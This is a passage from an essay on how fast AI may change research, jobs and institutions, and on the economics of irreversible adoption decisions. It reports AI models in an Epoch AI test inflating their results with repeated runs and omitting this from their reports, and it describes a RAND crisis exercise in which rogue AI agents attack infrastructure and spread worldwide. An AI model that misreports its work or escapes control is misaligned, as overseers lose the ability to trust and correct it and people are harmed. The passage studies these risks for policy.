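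It is unclear whether people who learn with AI from the start will develop weaker skills. In another letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees may learn to wait for the AI's markings and never develop an expert's way of searching. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality. Six doctors are far too few to settle the question, and the Turkish experiment suggests the answer will depend on how teachers use the AI.

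Even if AI can help people learn, employers may hire too few beginners. A firm that trains beginners pays for years of slow work, and its rivals can then hire them away, so each firm has some reason to leave the training to others. AI strengthens this reason by taking over the simple tasks that used to cover part of the cost of employing beginners. A firm that later wanted to return to human work could normally hire experts from its competitors, but not if they had all stopped training beginners at about the same time.

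## Whether change will outrun the institutions that correct mistakes

An engineering firm that stops training beginners may see no shortage of experts for ten years, and by then the mistake is expensive to correct. Societies face similar delays. Before they can correct a harm, somebody has to notice it, enough people have to agree on a remedy, and an institution has to act. Meanwhile the harm may grow and people may come to depend on its cause, so a change that would have been easy to undo in its first year may become too disruptive to undo.

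### A harm that doubles and a law that takes four years

Suppose landlords start using AI software to screen tenants, and it wrongly rejects 1,000 people in its first year. That number doubles every year as more landlords buy the software. A journalist takes a year to find the pattern, the legislature argues for two years, and the law banning the software takes another year to come into force.

| Year | Share of landlords using the software | People wrongly rejected that year |
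|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 3 | 20% | 4,000 |
| 4 | 40% | 8,000 |
| 5, without the law | 80% | 16,000 |

The software wrongly rejects 15,000 people before the law takes effect. If the process had taken two years instead of four, it would have prevented 12,000 of those rejections. Speed matters much less when a harm grows slowly. If wrongful rejections had grown 5% a year, there would have been about 4,300 in four years, and the two-year process would have prevented about 2,300 of them.

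Dependence on the technology also grows. A ban would have inconvenienced one landlord in twenty in the first year and four in five by the fifth, when many of them would have dismissed the staff who used to check references. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

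Real harms do not double forever, and a regulator that already has the necessary powers can act much faster than a legislature, as Italy's regulator did against ChatGPT. But officials who hurry may choose badly, as the American government perhaps did when its order took Fable 5 offline.

If landlords adopted the software ten times as fast, nearly all of them would be using it within about five months, before the journalist had finished the story.

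### The case for a century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They expect this could bring much longer healthy lives and great wealth, and they do not claim it would be worse than slow progress. But they worry that people would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

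To show what AI-driven change might be like, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote of the real crisis that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

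If people had also thought and acted ten times as fast, history would have followed the same course on earlier dates. The danger comes from speeding up technology but not people. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology arrives on its real dates but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology moved ten times as fast, a legislature that took four years to regulate the technology of 1925 would see its law take effect among the technology of 1965.

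They expect such a speed-up because human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continued. AI research effort is measured here by how many human researchers could contribute as much. The 25-fold figure comes from multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

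MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human research effort. This compares growth of 2,400% a year with growth of 4%, which makes the difference look larger than it is. The difference is still enormous. At these rates, AI effort doubles about every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years, so AI effort doubles roughly 80 times as often.

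It also means that the change could come with little warning. One year before AI research effort equalled human effort, it would be only 4% as large, and two years before, less than 0.2%. One year after, it would be about 25 times as large.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first and people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year and is about ten million times larger after a decade. By their model, that would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress at today's rate.

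The argument makes several assumptions:

- **AI can do the research.** It must match people at almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this likely within two decades and possible within one.
- **Growth continues afterwards.** They expect the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before electricity and other constraints stop them. After that, progress would depend on better algorithms and on running more copies.
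- **Thinking can largely make up for slow experiments.** Without this, extra AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.
- **Developers keep going.** An agreement to slow research, which many employees of the AI labs want to make possible, would change the forecast.

AI might also improve its own algorithms in a self-sustaining loop. For this to accelerate progress, each doubling of research effort must at least double the efficiency of the software. If the first generation of AI systems doubled the performance of the next, but that generation improved its successor by only 50%, the acceleration would soon fade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of an accelerating loop is roughly even, but their conservative scenario does not depend on one.

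### What more thinking cannot speed up

Some parts of research take time however clever the researchers are. Suppose a new drug needs four years of thinking and laboratory design, then six years of trials in which doctors wait to see what happens to patients. If AI reduced the first four years to nothing, the drug would still take six years, and development would be only about 1.7 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if no more than a tenth of the original time is fixed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it also applies to building a factory or getting permission for a power station.

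MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow progress, so they assume that a century of progress in a decade would need about 10,000-fold growth in research effort, ten times what their simple model suggests. Even their conservative scenario provides a thousand times that much growth. But the tenfold allowance is a guess, and they also assume that enough thinking can replace waiting, which would be wrong if the six years of trials cannot be shortened.

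They reply that better thinking could make each experiment more informative, and that researchers could run many experiments at once or replace some with simulations. In the drug example, AI might identify most failures before trials began, so the same six years could produce many more successful drugs. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and eventually robots to work in them. The robots may take a while. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

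They also point out that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth of it could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it means that change could outrun some institutions while leaving others plenty of time. Very fast progress in mathematics and software would put great pressure on the people who protect computer networks, and much less on those who approve drugs.

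Even a finished invention has little effect on most people until firms adopt it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to remain slow. Slow adoption protects people from harms that require many users, like those from the tenant-screening software. It protects them much less from a new weapon or hacking technique, which can do harm with only a few users.

AI might speed up the institutions too. If it had found the pattern in the rejections immediately, the law in the example would have arrived a year earlier, after 7,000 wrongful rejections instead of 15,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers could help a lot, but people would still need time to understand the advice and argue about it, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. Some of the hardest decisions may also come before anyone has a reliable AI adviser.

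Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that societies eventually developed norms and institutions that controlled every earlier technological upheaval, including the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. But he notes that governing the printing press took decades. His examples show that institutions can adapt when they have decades to do so, which MacAskill and Moorhouse could accept without changing their argument.

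### Whether AI research has already sped up

In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that AI was automating some of the work but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab's internal measure of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

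The following month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. By then AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

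The two statements can be reconciled. AI can do much of the coding without greatly speeding up research, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for them to finish. If coding took a fifth of research time, eliminating it would make research only 25% faster. The lab's models may also have improved between the report and the interview. Kavukcuoglu gave no measured speed-up, so the report is the better evidence about pace, at least up to October.

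*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by Epoch AI. Researchers gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved only 15% of that technique's gains, and even these seem to have come from existing methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

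Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which let luck make a useless method look better. Their reports barely mentioned this or left it out, so people had to check everything, which reduces the time that automation saves. Newer models had probably been trained on the paper but still did not fully match its results, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

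This is only one research problem, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a similar contrast in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Six models tested on 11 realistic tasks could not yet automate the group's own work, but within six months the best models had gone from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Success is harder to judge in research than in a game, because much of research consists of working out whether a result is real.

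Investors are betting that the remaining difficulties will be overcome. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Another company, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system to improve its own AI first. The funding is good evidence of what investors expect, but it does not show that AI can improve itself in this way.

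Forecasters have drawn different conclusions from the same year. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

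The researcher Ege Erdil still expects full automation to take longer. His median estimate was 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published two weeks later. But he also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even a government that accepted his forecast would therefore face about a one-in-five chance of having very little time.

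Mathematics is of limited help in judging whether AI will bring a century of progress in a decade, because rapid progress in mathematics would be consistent with either answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected it to be among the fields that sped up most, because mathematicians can do so much by reasoning alone. People who doubt such rapid change overall mostly cite the need for experiments, factories and customers, which proofs don't require.

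### Missing white-collar jobs

Employment figures give some idea of how quickly AI is affecting people outside the labs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report on the labour market by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

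The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. AI is only a possible cause. Higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, and companies that hired heavily during the pandemic may still be shrinking. However, job advertisements do point towards AI. In industries that use it widely, the share of advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy the share had hardly changed.

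More recent figures are better for office workers. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that American employers had 214,000 more vacancies in October than in September. Vacancies rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, so they must have fallen in the rest of the economy. Layoffs stayed near historic lows. But the hiring rate did not change, and one month of extra vacancies is weak evidence that the longer decline has ended.

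Neither set of figures suggests that AI has overwhelmed the labour market. Governments have handled changes like a shortfall of about 4.5% over several years before. It is more worrying that, more than three and a half years after white-collar employment began to fall, researchers still cannot say how much of the fall AI caused. A hiring slowdown is also harder to notice than mass layoffs, because companies don't announce the jobs they decide not to create.

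### Which observations would favour each side

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is developing like earlier technologies or differently. Two directly concern institutions. One is whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, or harm grows faster than oversight. The other is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

Another of Makrehchi's tests is less useful here. He would count AI as normal as long as simple trends keep predicting its performance. But forecasts help only if someone has time to act on them. Research effort that grew exactly 25-fold every year would be perfectly predictable, and it could still leave a legislature decades behind.

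The table gives some more specific things to watch over the next few years.

| Observation | Favours a century in a decade | Favours slower change |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gains in AI ability for a given amount of computing power | They keep getting larger | They stay steady or shrink |
| AI agents' attempts to match a discovery they have not seen | They succeed and report their results accurately | They fall short, or people must check every result |
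| Time from discovery to widespread use in medicine, energy and manufacturing | It falls from years to months | It hardly changes |
| White-collar hiring once interest rates and pandemic hiring no longer explain the gap | It keeps falling, mostly where firms use AI heavily | It recovers |

The first measure separates the contribution of AI researchers from that of larger budgets, which a count of new models cannot do. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks in the autumn of 2026, but its parent company also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure that year. Measuring productivity inside the labs would also help. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a post by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who would radically shorten his forecast if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made the company's employees four times as productive.

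A steady pace of progress in 2027 would not settle the matter, because in MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures AI contributes very little to research until shortly before it overtakes people. It would count much more against their argument if AI could carry out whole research projects by itself and progress still did not accelerate. Erdil's longer forecast would become less plausible if the time from discovery to use began to fall sharply in fields that depend on experiments and construction.

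To judge whether institutions are failing, one would have to compare how long a harm takes to double with how long people take to find a remedy that works. Faster invention alone would not be enough evidence. Cybersecurity may be the first field where institutions fall behind, because in the autumn of 2026 attackers adopted AI agents faster than organisations fixed weaknesses they already knew about.

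## How to decide when a choice cannot be undone

Planners who build a road through an old forest cannot get the forest back if they regret it, but if they leave the forest alone, they can still build the road next year. Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) examined a case like this, a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who treat an uncertain benefit as certain to equal its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) reached much the same result.

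If people will know more later, the benefits of an irreversible act must exceed its costs by more than the value of keeping the choice open until then. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and they call the value of waiting its option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that waiting has this value only if people learn something in the meantime.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is deciding whether its schools should adopt an AI tutor. There is a 70% chance that the tutor is good, which would be worth 100, and a 30% chance that it does lasting damage to learning, which would be worth −200. The government has three options:

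- **Adopt irreversibly.** The schools get rid of their old materials and cannot go back.
- **Wait.** A year of research shows whether the tutor is harmful. The delay costs 20 if it is good.
- **Adopt reversibly.** The schools keep their old materials and drop the tutor once it has done 20 worth of harm.

| | If the tutor is good (70%) | If it is harmful (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt irreversibly | 100 | −200 | 10 |
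| Wait a year, then decide | 80 | 0 | 56 |
| Adopt reversibly | 100 | −20 | 64 |

Waiting is worth 46 more than irreversible adoption now, because on average it avoids 60 in damage and loses 14 through the delay. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would still approve adoption, since its value of 10 is greater than zero.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a business should invest now only when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In this example, irreversible adoption would be the better choice only if delay cost more than about 86 in the case where the tutor is good.

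An irreversible choice can therefore be the right one. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out that critics had confused the option value of waiting, which is never negative, with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative. If the delay cost 90, waiting would still be worth 7 because of what the government would learn, but adopting at once would be worth 10.

The government probably can't be sure that the chance of harm is 30%, but the ranking doesn't depend much on that figure. Waiting beats irreversible adoption whenever the chance of harm is above about 9%, and reversible adoption beats waiting whenever it is below 50%. Even if the research had only a 50% chance of detecting a harmful tutor, waiting would be worth 26, still more than the 10 for irreversible adoption.

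The ranking is much more sensitive to whether reversible adoption is really reversible. Waiting would be better if there were more than about a 15% chance that the schools could not drop a harmful tutor and so would suffer the full loss of 200. The chance could easily be that high if teachers had stopped preparing their own lessons.

The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in a straight line. When people can choose how much to commit, the prospect of learning can justify a larger commitment today. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that these exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice.

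### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Now suppose that nobody can discover the tutor's harms without using it in schools. After waiting a year, the government would face the same gamble with a smaller possible gain, and taking it would yield −4 on average. Refusing the tutor for good would be better, so waiting is worth nothing, while reversible adoption is still worth 64.

Long before ChatGPT, the economists Fisher and Hanemann distinguished dependent learning, where only the act itself reveals its consequences, from independent learning, where people can find out in another way. An oil company learns whether there is oil off the coast of California by drilling, which is dependent learning. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down, which is independent learning. They thought that independent learning was usually the better description when the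 uncertainty was about environmental damage.

They add that even if people can learn only by acting, it matters how much action that takes. A few exploratory wells may settle whether there is oil. If a trial in 20 schools would reveal as much about the tutor as a national launch, the need to learn from use is a reason to run the trial, but not to launch nationally.

### Why adoption might take decades

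*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the irreversibility effect to a whole economy. Each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If so, it damages every industry that uses it, and some of those industries cannot switch back. One of the paper's examples is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

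In this model, people learn just by watching time pass without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and assume that, if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, beginning with those where it could do the least harm. Adoption should usually speed up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

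They calculate that adoption should be very slow. They assume that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output and that half the industries using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

In this model, faster improvement in AI can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, partly because more capable AI is assumed to do more damage when people misuse it, so the potential damage grows as fast as the technology does. The model also discounts the future at 4% a year. At that rate, a permanent harm that grows by 2.6% a year is as bad as about 71 times its first year's damage, while one that grows by 3.8% is as bad as 500 times. The benefits grow too, but a short delay gives up only a small part of them. In industries where the damage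 would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so industries gain almost nothing by adopting it early. Some of the delay comes from this assumption and has little to do with danger. With growth of 2.6%, their equation implies that no industry should adopt the technology for about 18 years. If it were 25% more productive from the start, the safest industries should adopt it almost immediately, but full adoption would still take about 34 years. Gradual adoption therefore still makes sense with a more realistic starting point, but the exact number of years means little because nobody knows how likely or harmful a disaster would be.

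Without regulation, firms would adopt the technology too early because other people would bear part of the damage. The wrong industries might also adopt it first. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would be among the first to use it. A single tax on all users would slow adoption in every industry without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a separate tax for each industry, or a rule that bars the technology until a certain date from the industries where it is most dangerous.

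Regulators may not know how firms learn about risks. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for rules that would work reasonably well even in the worst case. The result is a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on how much firms can experiment.

### Gans's reply

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that people learn at the same speed whether or not they use AI. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so wider adoption makes discovery more likely.

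The table shows how the chance to learn should change early adoption. An optimist is a government that expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms on average, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from use | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| People learn from laboratory research | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists make no change |

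Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 3 in each. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A government that could learn nothing more about whether AI is harmful should adopt it everywhere if the chance of harm is below one third, and otherwise refuse it.

If people learn from use and adoption is reversible, the government should accept up to about a 49% chance of harm, because even a harmful first period gives it knowledge it can use in the second. The formula printed in Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where the derivation requires a plus, so it would allow a 90% chance.

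If adoption is irreversible, the government should adopt the technology partially. In the model, a government that puts the chance of harm at 30% sets first-period adoption at about 59% instead of adopting fully. If it puts the chance at 35%, it sets adoption at about 46%, although it would otherwise have refused the technology.

Which model fits better depends on the harm. In *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, Gans argues that misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real use. The hospital software that missed two thirds of sepsis cases supports his view, since it had seemed accurate in internal tests. But the Turkish experiment found a serious problem with chatbots by studying fewer than a thousand maths students. Finding that problem required real use, but not rapid national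 adoption.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments that could reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest that trying AI in a few industries might be worthwhile if people learn from using it. They therefore seem much closer to Gans on policy than their models would lead one to expect.

Learning from use also requires a warning that comes before the damage is permanent. An AI takeover of the kind Christiano fears would leave people no chance to apply what they learned. If a firm stops training beginners, its trial of AI may look successful for ten years before the harm shows. In both cases, the absence of visible harm would be weak evidence that AI was safe.

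### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's dilemma is that people know too little to control a technology well when it is new, and have too little power to control it later. They learn about the technology by using it, but using it also makes them depend on it. A trial is therefore easiest to reverse early on, when people have learned the least from it.

In the school example, the value of adopting the tutor depends heavily on the speed of correction. Suppose the harm from the tutor starts at 20 and doubles with each further year of use. If the government finds the problem within a year, reversible adoption is worth 64. If it takes two years, the harm reaches 40 and adoption is worth 58, slightly more than waiting. If it takes four years, as the law on tenant-screening software did in the earlier example, the harm reaches 160 and adoption is worth only 22. A government that usually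 takes four years to act should therefore wait, even if a quicker government would be right to adopt the same tutor.

Collingridge doubted that anyone could foresee a technology's social effects well enough for better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised people to choose technologies whose faults are easy to find and correct. For the schools, this could mean introducing the tutor in one year group at a time, or choosing a slightly worse tutor that lets them export their records and move to a competitor.

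Having an alternative to switch to also helps. Gans notes that military needs shaped early nuclear reactor designs, and that the industry then kept those designs although others might have been safer or more efficient. By the time people discover what is wrong with the dominant kind of AI, it may be so far ahead that no alternative is practical. He therefore wants public funding for several kinds of AI, including ones that few people use.

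The dilemma also applies to regulation. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, and may no longer be able to do anything useful if they act too late. Lawmakers commit to rules with limited knowledge, and companies that have paid to comply may not want those rules to change.

### Delay can be irreversible too

Waiting often closes off options. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where a government that cuts emissions spends money it can't recover, while one that waits for better science allows warming it can't reverse.

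In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest claims about the harm of delaying AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. If he is right, a year's delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and prefers this to the comparison some people make with Russian roulette. The patient might be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

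His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or give them an average of 1,400 more years. Launching would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%. If superintelligence would give people an average of only 60 more years, the limit would be 33%.

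In one case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk that launching superintelligence will kill everyone. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases, the risk at launch is still about 19%. At that point, another year of research would save about 2% of people from dying in a failed launch. But 2.5% would die of ordinary causes during that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the wait would also lose about 2% of people. Any further delay would lose more lives than it saved.

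Few people would accept a one-in-five chance of human extinction, and Bostrom's calculation doesn't show that they should, because it counts only the interests of people alive now. If future generations count as well, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach overall. Even among people alive now, the old and the sick have much more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, so no single date would be best for everyone.

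His advice on when to pause depends less on these assumptions. He wants developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", building a system capable of superintelligence fairly quickly and then pausing before they release it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks and months after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He would shorten the pause if the system passes its tests and lengthen it if the system keeps failing. This advice is sensible if developers can stop at that point, but Christiano doubts that they could, partly because thieves might take the system and carry on.

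### Losing a lead, and pauses that never end

Waiting may also fail because somebody else goes ahead. In the school example, waiting is valuable because it avoids the harm. Suppose the technology were a weapon or a hacking tool that could do the same harm to everyone if a rival country used it. With a 50% chance that the rival would go ahead, waiting would be worth 26, still more than the 10 from adopting at once. With an 80% chance, it would be worth only 8. A government that hurries because of competition therefore needs to be fairly sure that its rivals won't wait, and should consider whether its own haste makes them less likely to wait.

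A temporary delay can also become permanent. Bostrom worries that a short pause in AI development could turn into a ban that nobody formally decided to make permanent. The American restriction on streptococcus vaccine trials, which lasted for decades, shows that this can happen. But the risk has to be large to outweigh the value of learning. If there were a one-in-four chance that the schools' one-year wait would never end, waiting would be worth 42 instead of 56.

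Some of Bostrom's other concerns are harder to quantify. A government might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce a pause and keep it afterward. If chips and algorithms kept improving while nobody trained larger models, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. People might also decide that an early pause had been pointless and refuse to support a later one that they needed. These dangers depend on how a pause is designed, so they are stronger objections to some pauses than to others.

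### Precaution and its limits

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for choices that cannot be undone. A widely cited version appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment. Under this version, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) explain that international organisations promoted such guidelines because many uncertain situations of this kind were emerging around the world. They add that existing risk management theory was not very good at providing rules for cases where people expect to learn more about the damage over time.

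The Rio wording is fairly modest, because it rules out one excuse for inaction and requires the measures to be cost-effective. Under stronger versions, people must avoid an activity until someone proves it safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these versions are paralysing, because every option carries risks. A strong version would forbid schools to use an AI tutor that might harm learning, but it would also forbid the government to withhold one that might help failing pupils, who will not get those school years back.

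Sunstein nevertheless defends a narrower principle for irreversible harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that people should sometimes pay extra to keep their options open, much as investors pay for the right to buy something later. The right amount depends on how likely and serious the harm is, and on what they expect to learn.

Every decision is irreversible in a trivial sense, since a government that waits for a year can never have that year back. Sunstein accepts this, and it defeats any rule that simply forbids irreversible acts. The reasoning of Arrow, Fisher and Henry still holds, because it relies on a difference between the options. A government that waits can usually still adopt the tutor next year, for a slightly smaller benefit, but one that adopts it irreversibly can't change its mind. When waiting can also close off the other option, as it can for a patient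 who may die before the operation, irreversibility alone doesn't favour either side, and people have to compare what they would lose in each case.

The example also limits how much the government should spend to keep adoption reversible. If research can reveal the tutor's harms in advance, reversible adoption is worth 8 more than waiting, so the government should spend no more than 8 on keeping old materials and training teachers to work without the tutor. If only use can reveal the harms, the best alternative is irreversible adoption, and the government should be willing to spend up to 54.

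## What governments can prepare

A government that pays chemists to search for new drugs by hand may find in a few years that AI can do the same work in a week. Some people who expect superintelligence extend this reasoning to almost every problem and conclude that alignment is the only one worth working on now. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make all other preparation useless, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems for us.

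MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the point about drugs but reject the general argument. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they recommend early work on problems that will arrive before AI is capable and trustworthy enough to help, and on problems that people can solve only for a limited time.

### What cannot wait for better AI

A seizure of power is the clearest example of a problem that could arise before AI is capable enough to help fix it. A small group might take over a country using AI that is useful but well short of superintelligence. A later system might be able to find a way to restore the balance of power, but the group would control that system too.

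Governments can miss other opportunities because institutions change slowly. The Outer Space Treaty dates from 1967 and has hardly changed since, so a badly written replacement could still be in force when companies start mining asteroids. Politicians serve for years at a time, so voters may already have elected the people who will make the most important decisions about AI.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and the winner would control all the world's resources. They could agree that the winner will give the loser a fifth. Both would probably value the first fifth far more than the last. If the value of a share is its square root, the agreement has an expected value of 0.67 for each country, compared with 0.5 for a race without one. A country that had already won would refuse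 to sign, because sharing would reduce the value of its position from 1 to 0.89. The leading country would lose interest even earlier, once its chance of winning passed about 81%, so the two countries would need to agree before then.

The winner might also break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible is very hard. Their argument is stronger within a single country that already has courts and elections. Almost all Americans might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, but anyone who later comes to expect a place in such a group will have a reason to disagree.

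People who doubt that superintelligence is coming can accept most of this, because governments gain nothing by leaving a problem to AI if AI never becomes able to solve it.

### What players could not do in simulated crises

RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed AI crises with people who might have to manage them. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to sixteen players spend two hours acting as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

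The players first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

The players' first problem was that they did not know who had launched the attack. If China had, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, which they could hardly get while preparing for that conflict.

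Players also wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines, but did not know which machines were vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to coordinate a response. In every run, players wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

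From these discussions, Smith and colleagues drew five plans that the government should write in advance:

- **Public messages.** Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that they would wreck equipment the country needed.
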